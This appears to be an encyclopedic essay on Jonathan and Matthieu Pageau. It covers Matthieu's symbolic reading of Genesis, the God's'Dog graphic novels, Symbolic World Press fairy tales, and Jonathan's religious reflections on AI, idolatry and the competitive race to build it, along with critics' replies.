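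Time and space both come from heaven and earth, and neither word is used as it is in physics. According to the unofficial Symbolic Notes' *The Language of Creation Commentary*, heaven and earth unite in space but not in time. The Bible's images of space are the tree and the mountain, which stand still and have a top and a bottom. The images of time are a wheel and a snake eating its own tail. A house that still matches its blueprint would be an example of space in this sense, and its slow decay would be an example of time.

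One of Matthieu's examples, which an interviewer raised with Jonathan on The Symbolic World, is the scene in Genesis 2 where Adam names the animals. God forms the animals out of the ground, so they begin as earth, living bodies that nobody has yet identified. A name has no body and gathers many creatures under one meaning, so it belongs to heaven. Naming an animal gives it an identity and gives the name something to refer to. Adam is the right one to do this because God has just made him from dust and breath, so he contains both earth and heaven.

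This reading is attractive, and the dust and breath support it well. It fits less well with the reason for the scene in Genesis, where God is looking for a partner for Adam because he is alone. Heaven isn't always bodiless in Genesis either. In the first chapter it is also a vault that God makes on the second day, with water above it and birds flying across it. Matthieu could answer that the vault stands for whatever is above, but he would then be using his scheme to interpret the verse, so he couldn't also use the verse to prove the scheme.

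Readers rate the book highly, with an average of 4.43 out of 5 from 770 ratings on Goodreads' *The Language of Creation Quotes*. A long essay by a Christian blogger, The Full Creation's *Review of "The Language of Creation" by Matthieu Pageau* (2020), raises no objections to the book and recommends it as a corrective to mining the Bible for doctrines and to throwing out whatever offends modern taste. The blogger's best argument is that a film director would show the seasons passing with snow, then rain, then sun, because few viewers would understand a shot of the tilted earth going round the sun. That is a good reason to think that people find meaning in the world as it looks from the ground, but it does not establish that the writers of Genesis had Matthieu's scheme in mind.

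Rod Dreher, who later called Jonathan a prophet, found the book "kind of mind-blowing". In *Matthieu Pageau's Cosmos*, Dreher admits that he had put off buying the book because he lacked the training to judge its claims. A review by the theologian Alastair Roberts, which Dreher describes as highly favourable but critical in places, changed his mind.

Matthieu sets aside sociology, psychology and the physical sciences and tries to read the Bible on its own terms, so his evidence is that one pattern makes sense of many passages. Readers can check this for themselves, and it gives some support to his account of how Genesis holds together. It is much weaker evidence for his written claim that "every single phenomenon" fits the pattern. In the podcast interview he applied the pattern to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result about the limits of mathematical proof, which he compared to Eve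 bringing Adam a riddle. If the pattern can include that theorem, it is hard to think of anything it would exclude. He also claims that the stories in Genesis are foundational to Western science, which is a historical claim and needs historical evidence.

Jonathan ranks the experience of seeing the sun rise above the astronomer's account of it. Matthieu is more cautious on this point and writes that the material and spiritual views of the world are each incomplete without the other.

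### The dog-headed saint

The brothers also wrote fiction together. Around 2011 they finished a screenplay about Saint Christopher, whom some Eastern icons show with a dog's head. Pageau (2021), in *God's'Dog Graphic Novel*, says some Hollywood studios asked to see it but found it too strange. The brothers are the only source for this account. Jonathan also carved an icon of the dog-headed saint, which a New York gallery exhibited. In 2013 he wrote two articles about the saint for the Orthodox Arts Journal. The subject suited him because a man with a dog's head is an extreme example of "the margin".

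The screenplay became a series of graphic novels, drawn by Cord Nielson and coloured by Felipe Cartin. In the first, *God's'Dog: Monster* (2022), Saint George leads pilgrims to the Holy Land while a misshapen creature called Reprobus follows them. Most of the pilgrims fear him, and some want George, a famous killer of dragons, to kill him, but George refuses. Meanwhile, King Nimrod and a band of thieves are hunting for the world's first relic, the skins in which God clothed Adam. These are the "garments of skin" from Jonathan's 2012 essays on craft. As the fighting goes on, some of the pilgrims come to see Reprobus differently.

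The fullest independent review is The Splintering's *Crowdfunding Review* (2022), by a comics reader who paid $30 for the hardcover and gave the project an A–. He enjoyed the sparse dialogue and the rhythm of the panels. He noticed that Reprobus sometimes looks more like a lion than a dog, and he warned religious purists about the chronology, because by tradition Christopher died in 251 and George in 303, and Nimrod comes from Genesis. He thought the book read like a prologue and that readers who did not recognise the religious references would miss a little.

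Pageau funded the book through the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. The campaign opened on 31 October 2021 with a minimum of $30,000. *Jonathan Pageau's Christian graphic novel soars over $160k in crowdfunding* (Isidorou, 2021) reported that it had raised $162,047 with just under a month to go. The campaign's own page lists a final total of $233,631 from 3,954 backers, and is better evidence than The Splintering's reviewer, who put the total at more than $300,000.

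Pageau had agreed to defer his share of the profit, and he wanted to raise $200,000 so that Nielson could draw the series full time. The campaign passed that figure, but Nielson is not credited on the second volume, *God's'Dog: Warrior*. The Splintering's *God’s’Dog* (2024) names Matt Sheean and Jesse White as the volume's illustrators. The second campaign raised $149,534 from 1,862 backers (Pageau, *God's'Dog*, 2024). It had fewer than half as many backers as the first, but the average pledge rose from $59 to about $80.

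### How the press began

Accounts differ on how this led to Symbolic World Press, the company that now publishes Pageau's books. His official biography says the success of the first *God's'Dog* campaign encouraged him to start it. An announcement on The Symbolic World places the launch after the 2023 campaign for his first fairy tale, and Symbolic World Press credits both projects. Pageau's words at the time mostly reconcile these accounts. In the video that opened the fairy-tale campaign, transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Snow White Kickstarter is Now LIVE!*, he promised to use the profits to start a new publishing company. It seems that the success of *God's'Dog* gave him the confidence to start the company, and that he planned to fund it with the profits from *Snow White*.

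Book and Mortar Record Store's *God's' Dog* gives a date that does not fit. It lists a paperback of *Monster* from Symbolic World Press as published on 15 November 2022, about seven months before that video. Pageau may have been using the name before he set up the company.

Pageau owns and runs the press, and he initiates and directs every book. Heather Pollington, a British film artist, is its creative director, and Richard Rohlin is its operations director. The press describes itself as "appalled" by the worldviews in current children's literature, and it sells his fairy tales as the alternative.

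### Rewriting Snow White

Pageau first wrote *Snow White* as a short play for his children. When he returned to it after *God's'Dog*, he planned eight fairy tales that share a world and some characters. He knew that *Shrek* and the television series *Once Upon a Time* had already mixed fairy tales. In Petersonsphere's *The Art Behind 'Snow White and the Widow Queen' with Heather Pollington*, he says he wanted to do "something similar" without the cynicism. Adults would get a second layer of meaning instead of jokes that children wouldn't understand.

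The familiar story of Snow White comes from the Brothers Grimm and from Disney. In the Grimms' version, the stepmother tries to kill Snow White with laces, then a comb, then an apple, and finally has to dance in red-hot iron shoes until she dies. Disney's version keeps the apple, but a kiss wakes Snow White and the queen falls from a cliff.

*Snow White and the Widow Queen* (2023) has the three attempts and the kiss, but Pageau changes their meaning. The stepmother is a widow who wants the prince for herself. She gives up hair, nails and blood for her spells, ruining her looks as she tries to remain the fairest. Each time she visits the dwarves' cottage, she tempts Snow White to think about beauty as she does, and Snow White partly gives in. The dwarves are thieves until Snow White reforms them. She also tells an over-eager prince not to "awaken love until its time", a line adapted from the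 Song of Songs, and her words later help bring about the happy ending.

Pageau made some of these changes to bring out parallels with the Bible. He had long noticed that Snow White has a temptation, an apple and a fall into sleep, but felt that the connection with Eden was "just right out of reach", and his version makes that connection explicit. Pollington did not want to draw a snake on the cover, so she put a serpentine pattern around the border. Pageau also took his style from scripture, keeping descriptions short and leaving out what the characters feel.

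The biggest change comes at the end, when Snow White releases her stepmother from a dungeon and lets her live in the woods. *Hazarding to Turn a Mirror to the Beauty*, an essay on Pageau's site The Symbolic World, presents this as compassion and as a way of leaving chaos "out there", past the edge of ordinary life. The stepmother ends up on the outside, like Pageau's cathedral gargoyles. Pageau also spared her because he needed her for a later book.

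In *Fairy Tales as Guides to Reality*, Bernardo Aparicio García, the publisher of Dappled Things, praises Pageau for drawing out what was already in the stories and avoiding forced readings. This is fair to Pageau's treatment of beauty, since the magic mirror makes beauty the subject in every well-known version of Snow White. It is less convincing about the parallel with Eden, which Pageau has strengthened and which some versions of the tale lack. In "Gold-Tree and Silver-Tree", a Scottish relative of the tale, there is no apple, and the jealous queen stabs the girl's finger with something poisoned.

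Pollington's pictures have won at least as much praise as the text. She discovered medieval art around 2017 while researching designs for the sequel to Disney's *Maleficent*, a film that García cites as an example of a bad fairy-tale retelling. She liked how medieval artists fitted several moments of a story into one image, and combined this technique with Byzantine ornament and early twentieth-century book illustration. She also turned a pattern from the mosaics at Ravenna into snowflakes.

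Pageau also uses the history of Snow White films to argue for a traditional retelling. Disney's rivals, the Fleischer brothers, had released a surreal *Snow White* starring Betty Boop in 1933, so Disney's traditional film of 1937 was a deliberate choice. Pageau believes that he is in the same position. The European Conservative's *Jonathan Pageau, A New Snow White, and Resisting Postmodernism* repeated the comparison while the campaign was still raising money.

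### Jack, Rapunzel and the rest of the series

Eloïse Scherrer illustrated the second tale, *Jack and the Fallen Giants*. Pageau was taking advance orders for it in October 2024 (*A Special Look Behind the Scenes at Symbolic World Press*). Pollington returned to illustrate the third, *Rapunzel and the Evil Witch* (2025), in which the tales' shared world begins to matter to the plot. The prince who climbs the tower is Snow White's son, and the witch who throws him down into the thorns seems to be Snow White's stepmother. The prince's sister marries Jack, who becomes king in the prince's place. The prince is then free to live in a cottage with Rapunzel and their twins, next door to an old couple who are secretly her parents.

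*Book Review* (2025), on the family blog Zombie Parent's Guide, recommends both *Snow White* and *Rapunzel*. The blogger liked that Rapunzel acts for herself but also needs other people's help, and noticed that many of the pictures show three moments at once. García liked that the happy ending doesn't undo all the harm the characters have caused. The Chained Muse, a poetry site, calls Pageau a "master of symbolism". These reviewers were sympathetic to the project and found little wrong with the books. García had asked Pollington about printing her art, which his magazine ran in the same issue as the review.

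Symbolic World Press calls *Snow White* a "momentous success" but gives no sales figures to support the claim. The book costs $39.99 and has 53 pages and 20 colour illustrations. A signed leather-bound edition has a regular price of $299.99. A companion book, *The Symbolism of Snow White* (2023), explains the symbols and costs $14.99. In August 2026 the press listed a similar 48-page guide to *Rapunzel* for readers of 16 and over, but it was not in stock.

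Five tales remain to be published in Symbolic World Press' *Tales for Once & Ever* series: *The Valiant Little Tailor*, *Sleeping Beauty*, *The Boy and the Giant*, *Rumplestiltskin* and *Cinderella*. In 2023 Pageau named *Cinderella* among the next in line, but it is now listed last. He has published about one book a year and at that rate would finish the series around 2030.

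## Lectures and conversations on artificial intelligence

Pageau, who trained as a painter, came to artificial intelligence through two older interests. In his 2012 essays, he complained that inventors do not ask what their inventions are for. His belief that higher beings act through groups of people also gave him a way to talk about machines that seem to have a will.

People who already knew Pageau invited him to speak about AI. He had lectured on the Last Judgment at Ralston College, a small humanities college in Savannah, Georgia, and spoken at its 2025 symposium before this invitation, according to the college's *Introducing our Speakers for AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026). His other large audience was at ARC, which Peterson helped to found.

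### Watchers and golems

In The Symbolic World's *Egregores, AI and the Golem* (2022), Pageau discussed AI at some length with Daniel Townhead and Kenneth Florence, two contributors to his website. The site dates the conversation to 7 November 2023, but a podcast feed lists it under 8 July 2022. The earlier date must be right, because the three men treat the controversy over Google's chatbot LaMDA, which broke in June 2022, as that week's news. The conversation therefore took place some months before the release of ChatGPT.

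Their main subject was the word "egregore", which usually means a being that arises from, or directs, the shared will of a group. It comes from the Greek for "wakeful" and refers to the Watchers, the fallen angels of the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish work that most Bibles leave out. Townhead and Florence trace how the meaning changed in *The Symbolic World vs Egregores, Part 1*. Nineteenth-century occultists used the word for a spirit that a group created or summoned as its servant. In the twentieth century it came to include unplanned beings that supposedly arose from mass movements such as Nazism. More recently, the commentator BJ Campbell applied it to social networks, where moral rules keep changing although nobody seems to set them.

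Pageau had dismissed the word because these later users thought that people produce the higher being, while he thinks it comes first. Townhead and Florence largely agreed, and supported him with a passage that had been omitted from a quotation. Valentin Tomberg, a Christian esoteric writer who held that humans create egregores, had quoted a Tibetan hermit on the subject but left out the hermit's illustration. The hermit said that fish never come to dry ground, but will swim into a pond if someone digs a channel to it from the river. On this view, people only open the way for beings that already exist. The missing passage is good evidence of what the hermit believed, but not of whether he was right.

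In their second article, Townhead and Florence examined Pageau's habit of treating an organisation and the spirit behind it as one being. They asked whether it is like anything to be London or Sony. If the New York Stock Exchange is Mammon, the biblical name for wealth as a false god, the London exchange must be Mammon too, yet the two act separately and sometimes compete. Giving each exchange its own spirit doesn't solve the problem, because a new spirit would have to form whenever somebody founded an exchange, and Pageau denies that beings emerge this way. They suggested keeping "egregore" for "headless" structures, in which several spirits mix and none is in charge.

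Pageau took the criticism well. On The Symbolic World he divided higher beings into those aligned with God, parasites that feed on a larger body for their own ends, and headless ones with no clear purpose. Townhead then asked whether "golem" might be a better word for man-made systems. In the Jewish legend, a rabbi of Prague makes a creature to protect the city and has to remove the divine name from it when it gets out of control. Pageau agreed that "golem" suited Facebook, Twitter and probably AI better than "egregore", since a group of people had deliberately made them.

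Pageau still thought that something else might be speaking through the machine. Google had suspended an engineer who believed LaMDA was conscious, and the engineer had published a conversation in which LaMDA produced a fable about a monster in human skin that threatened the other animals. Pageau suggested that the fable reflected the view, common online, that humans are ruining the planet. That explanation is sensible and doesn't require a spirit. But he added that it didn't matter whether the fable was a projection of human fantasies or the machine's own answer, though the difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to decide whether a higher being is involved.

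He was more persuasive about power. In the Book of Revelation, a beast has an image made and gives it speech, and people worship it. Pageau concluded from this that whoever controls a speaking machine will gain power over the people who revere it. When a guest said that listeners would always sense something slightly wrong with such a machine, Pageau answered that they might come to worship the wrongness.

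The next year he talked about technology with Jacob Howland, a scholar of ancient philosophy. Mosaic's *Artificial Intelligence and Idolatry in the Garden of Eden* (2023) recommended the conversation as "considerably clearer" than most speculation about AI. The Symbolic World's *Technological Cannibalism* opens with a prediction that language models would start to train on their own output and degenerate, but so far they have become far more capable.

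### Vervaeke, Schindler and the question of life

In early 2024, Pageau joined Vervaeke and the Catholic philosopher D. C. Schindler for a two-hour discussion on Climbing Mount Sophia, Ken Lowry's YouTube channel. Pageau released it on his podcast, The Symbolic World, on 9 March as *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*.

Vervaeke was the most hopeful of the three. He called the language models of the time a "pantomime" of intelligence because they drew on what humans had already written and did not care whether their answers were true. Some of his evidence, such as his remark that they could not write a good school philosophy essay, is now out of date, but his main argument does not depend on it. He argued that a machine has to care about correcting its own mistakes to be rational, and that only something that maintains itself, as living things do, can care about anything. He said that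 if engineers choose to build such machines, they should raise them as parents raise children and teach them to love what is true, good and beautiful. The machines might then become wise and help people become wiser. If this failed, people would at least learn what is special about themselves.

Schindler doubted that anyone could build such a thing. He said that engineers test whether a machine behaves intelligently, but that intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting. In his view, a living thing is a whole from the start and passes that wholeness on to its offspring, whereas a maker has to assemble a machine from parts. Vervaeke replied that aeroplanes really fly, although people make them and they do not work like birds. Schindler accepted this but said a flying machine is still not a bird and has no experience of being one. He worried less about machines attacking people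 than about people reshaping their homes, music and habits to suit machines.

Pageau himself worried that greed was driving the development of AI, and that Mammon was therefore at work behind the machines. His example was Elon Musk, who called OpenAI's work extremely dangerous and then started building a rival chatbot. Pageau also argued that everything people make derives from their own consciousness, so AI will either increase somebody's power or live as a parasite on human minds. He feared idolatry too, because people who put a machine above themselves are really submitting to the companies that own it. The Quebec government had recently sent his daughter a survey asking whether students would confide in an AI counsellor, on the grounds that it would have no human prejudices.

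Pageau sided with Schindler on whether people can make a living mind. He said that the unity of a thing "comes from heaven", even for a car, because the builder must have the purpose before gathering the parts. The example supports Vervaeke's side at least as much, because if a car can get its unity from a purpose in the builder's mind, Pageau needs a further reason why a thinking machine could not.

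Pageau's sharpest disagreement with Vervaeke was about wisdom. Pageau argued that an immensely powerful machine built for profit is unlikely to become a sage, since sages are nearly invisible and people often want to kill the ones they notice. Vervaeke answered that a machine's capacity for care and humility might grow along with its intelligence. He also rejected Pageau's claim that warnings reach nobody, saying that people inside the AI companies were listening to him and trying to persuade their colleagues.

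Pageau's most original suggestion was that training a language model resembles divination. Ancient diviners threw objects and interpreted the random results. In his account, a model produces random connections, people judge them, and after many rounds an intelligent pattern that nobody chose comes through. The comparison fits only the later stage of training, when people rate the model's answers. It leaves out the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict human writing. His practical worry still holds, because human writing is full of old habits such as scapegoating, and a model could repeat them in ways its makers do not notice. Pageau told secular listeners that they could replace "gods" with long-standing patterns of motivation. That version is just as strong a warning and can be tested on actual models.

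Pageau was not hostile to AI. He had been trying ChatGPT and found it good at suggesting connections between images if the user already had some insight.

### Whom does the Grail serve?

By the end of 2025, Pageau had discussed AI and possession with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. The episode notes on Podverse also advertised Martin Shaw's course on the quest for the Holy Grail. The Grail soon became central to Pageau's comments on AI.

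Pageau and McGilchrist spoke at Ralston College's symposium in Savannah on 9 May 2026, along with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. The college's *AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026) introduces Pageau as a theologian who understands the symbolic structures that AI can mimic but not embody. According to the college's outline in *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Jonathan Pageau*, he used the stories of Prometheus, the Grail, Moloch and the Tower of Babel in his lecture, "Whom Does AI Serve? Sacrifice in a Digital Age" (Pageau, 2026), to argue that the important questions are what people want technological power for and what they will sacrifice to get it.

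In June he closed the second day of the ARC conference with a keynote on the same question. The organisers' description confirms the question but includes little of his argument. The details come from Video Highlight's *You'll stop using ChatGPT after listening to this* (2026), a machine-made summary that is more reliable on his topics than on his wording.

Pageau seems to have started with the legend that the medieval scholar Albert the Great owned a bronze head that could speak. He then turned to Balin, a knight who commits murder as a guest in the Grail castle and brings disaster on the kingdom. Pageau takes the castle's two treasures, the Grail and a holy lance, to stand for abundance and power, the two things that people want from technology. Arthur's knights go looking for the Grail, but they need to ask whom it serves. Pageau complains that modern people celebrate the discovery without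 asking that question.

In the oldest surviving version of the story, by the twelfth-century poet Chrétien de Troyes, the Grail serves the wounded king's old father, who lives on the wafer it carries. AI has no single beneficiary. When Schindler asked in 2024 what problem AI was meant to solve, Vervaeke said that people build computers to help with problems of every sort. The same model may serve a patient, a shareholder and an army. It is still worth asking who owns it, who profits and who loses, and investigators can often find out. Pageau's claim that a single master stands behind all these users is a religious one, which he draws from the biblical choice between God and Mammon.

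Pageau painted the Tower of Babel as a student, and in 2022 he explained why he compares it to technology. He said the builders tried to contain everything within their own structure, and that social networks become rigid and tyrannical in the same way because they serve nothing higher than themselves.

### Moloch and the race to build

Moloch is the god to whom some people in the Bible sacrifice their children. Ralston lists Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" among the works Pageau mentioned. Alexander uses the name for competition in which anyone who gives up something valuable gains an advantage, so everyone else has to give it up too and all end up worse off. Pageau applies this to AI, arguing that companies and countries keep building because they fear losing to each other, or to China, and sacrifice jobs and mental health in the process.

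This improves on his 2024 argument, in which he mostly blamed greed. A company with no interest in getting rich might still join the race if it thought a more reckless rival would otherwise win.

People in the AI industry are indeed afraid of what they are building. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke of "immense and grave risks" on a World Economic Forum podcast while predicting that AI would help to cure cancer. In September 2026, AFP (2026) reported that workers had resigned from major AI companies with warnings about threats to human life. The following month, the writer Eli Pariser attended a conference of AI researchers and executives, where he found dread "bordering on panic" (*What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser, 2026). It is harder to show that fear of rivals keeps them working on it, since money, ambition and hope for cures also give them reasons to continue.

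Fear of rivals is enough to explain the race, so none of this is evidence of an actual Moloch, just as the mall Santa was not evidence of a higher being. In 2024 Pageau compared the agency behind AI to a program running through society that no individual can control. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI who was not replying to him, argued on a Carnegie Council podcast that AI is not inevitable and reflects deliberate human decisions. Talk of a god could give executives an excuse for those decisions. Pageau would probably answer that he asks everyone, including executives, whom they serve.

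### What he recommends

Pageau's advice at ARC was mostly personal. He said people should work out whether they are serving Mammon or Moloch, and keep up their memory, skills, friendships and prayer instead of handing everything to a machine. He wanted schools to educate the whole person, with more attention to the arts and less to job training. He rejected escaping to other planets or merging with machines, and said that people who cultivate wisdom and virtue will cope best with whatever comes.

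This is reasonable advice about living with AI, and a family or school could follow it on its own, but it is a weak answer to Moloch. If competition traps people who would rather stop, making some of them wiser will not free them, because a company can replace an engineer who resigns and a rival can overtake a company that slows down. Getting out usually takes an agreement that binds all the competitors. In 2024, Vervaeke gave the example of the limits governments had placed on nuclear weapons.

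Pageau proposed no law, treaty or regulation in the 2022 and 2024 conversations, and the accounts of his 2026 lectures mention none. Pope Leo XIV went further in an encyclical presented on 25 May 2026, between Pageau's two lectures. According to KQED's *Why Pope Leo Wants to 'Disarm' A.I* (2026), the pope urged technology companies and policymakers to put human and moral concerns above profit.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to either lecture. The novelist Alice Walker may have been an admirer. *Whom Does the Grail Serve?*, posted on Alice Walker's Garden on 25 June 2026, praises a talk on AI as "a deeply human response to our dilemma" but does not name the speaker. The most searching criticism comes from Townhead, Florence and Vervaeke, who all spoke to Pageau as friends.

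Pageau came closer to a remedy for the race in September 2026, when he and Christian Roy discussed the French thinker Jacques Ellul and the Christian idea of "non-power" in *Technological Madness* (Pageau, 2026). For Ellul, non-power meant choosing not to do something one can do. An AI company could practise this by declining to build a more powerful model, but it would probably fall behind unless its rivals did the same.
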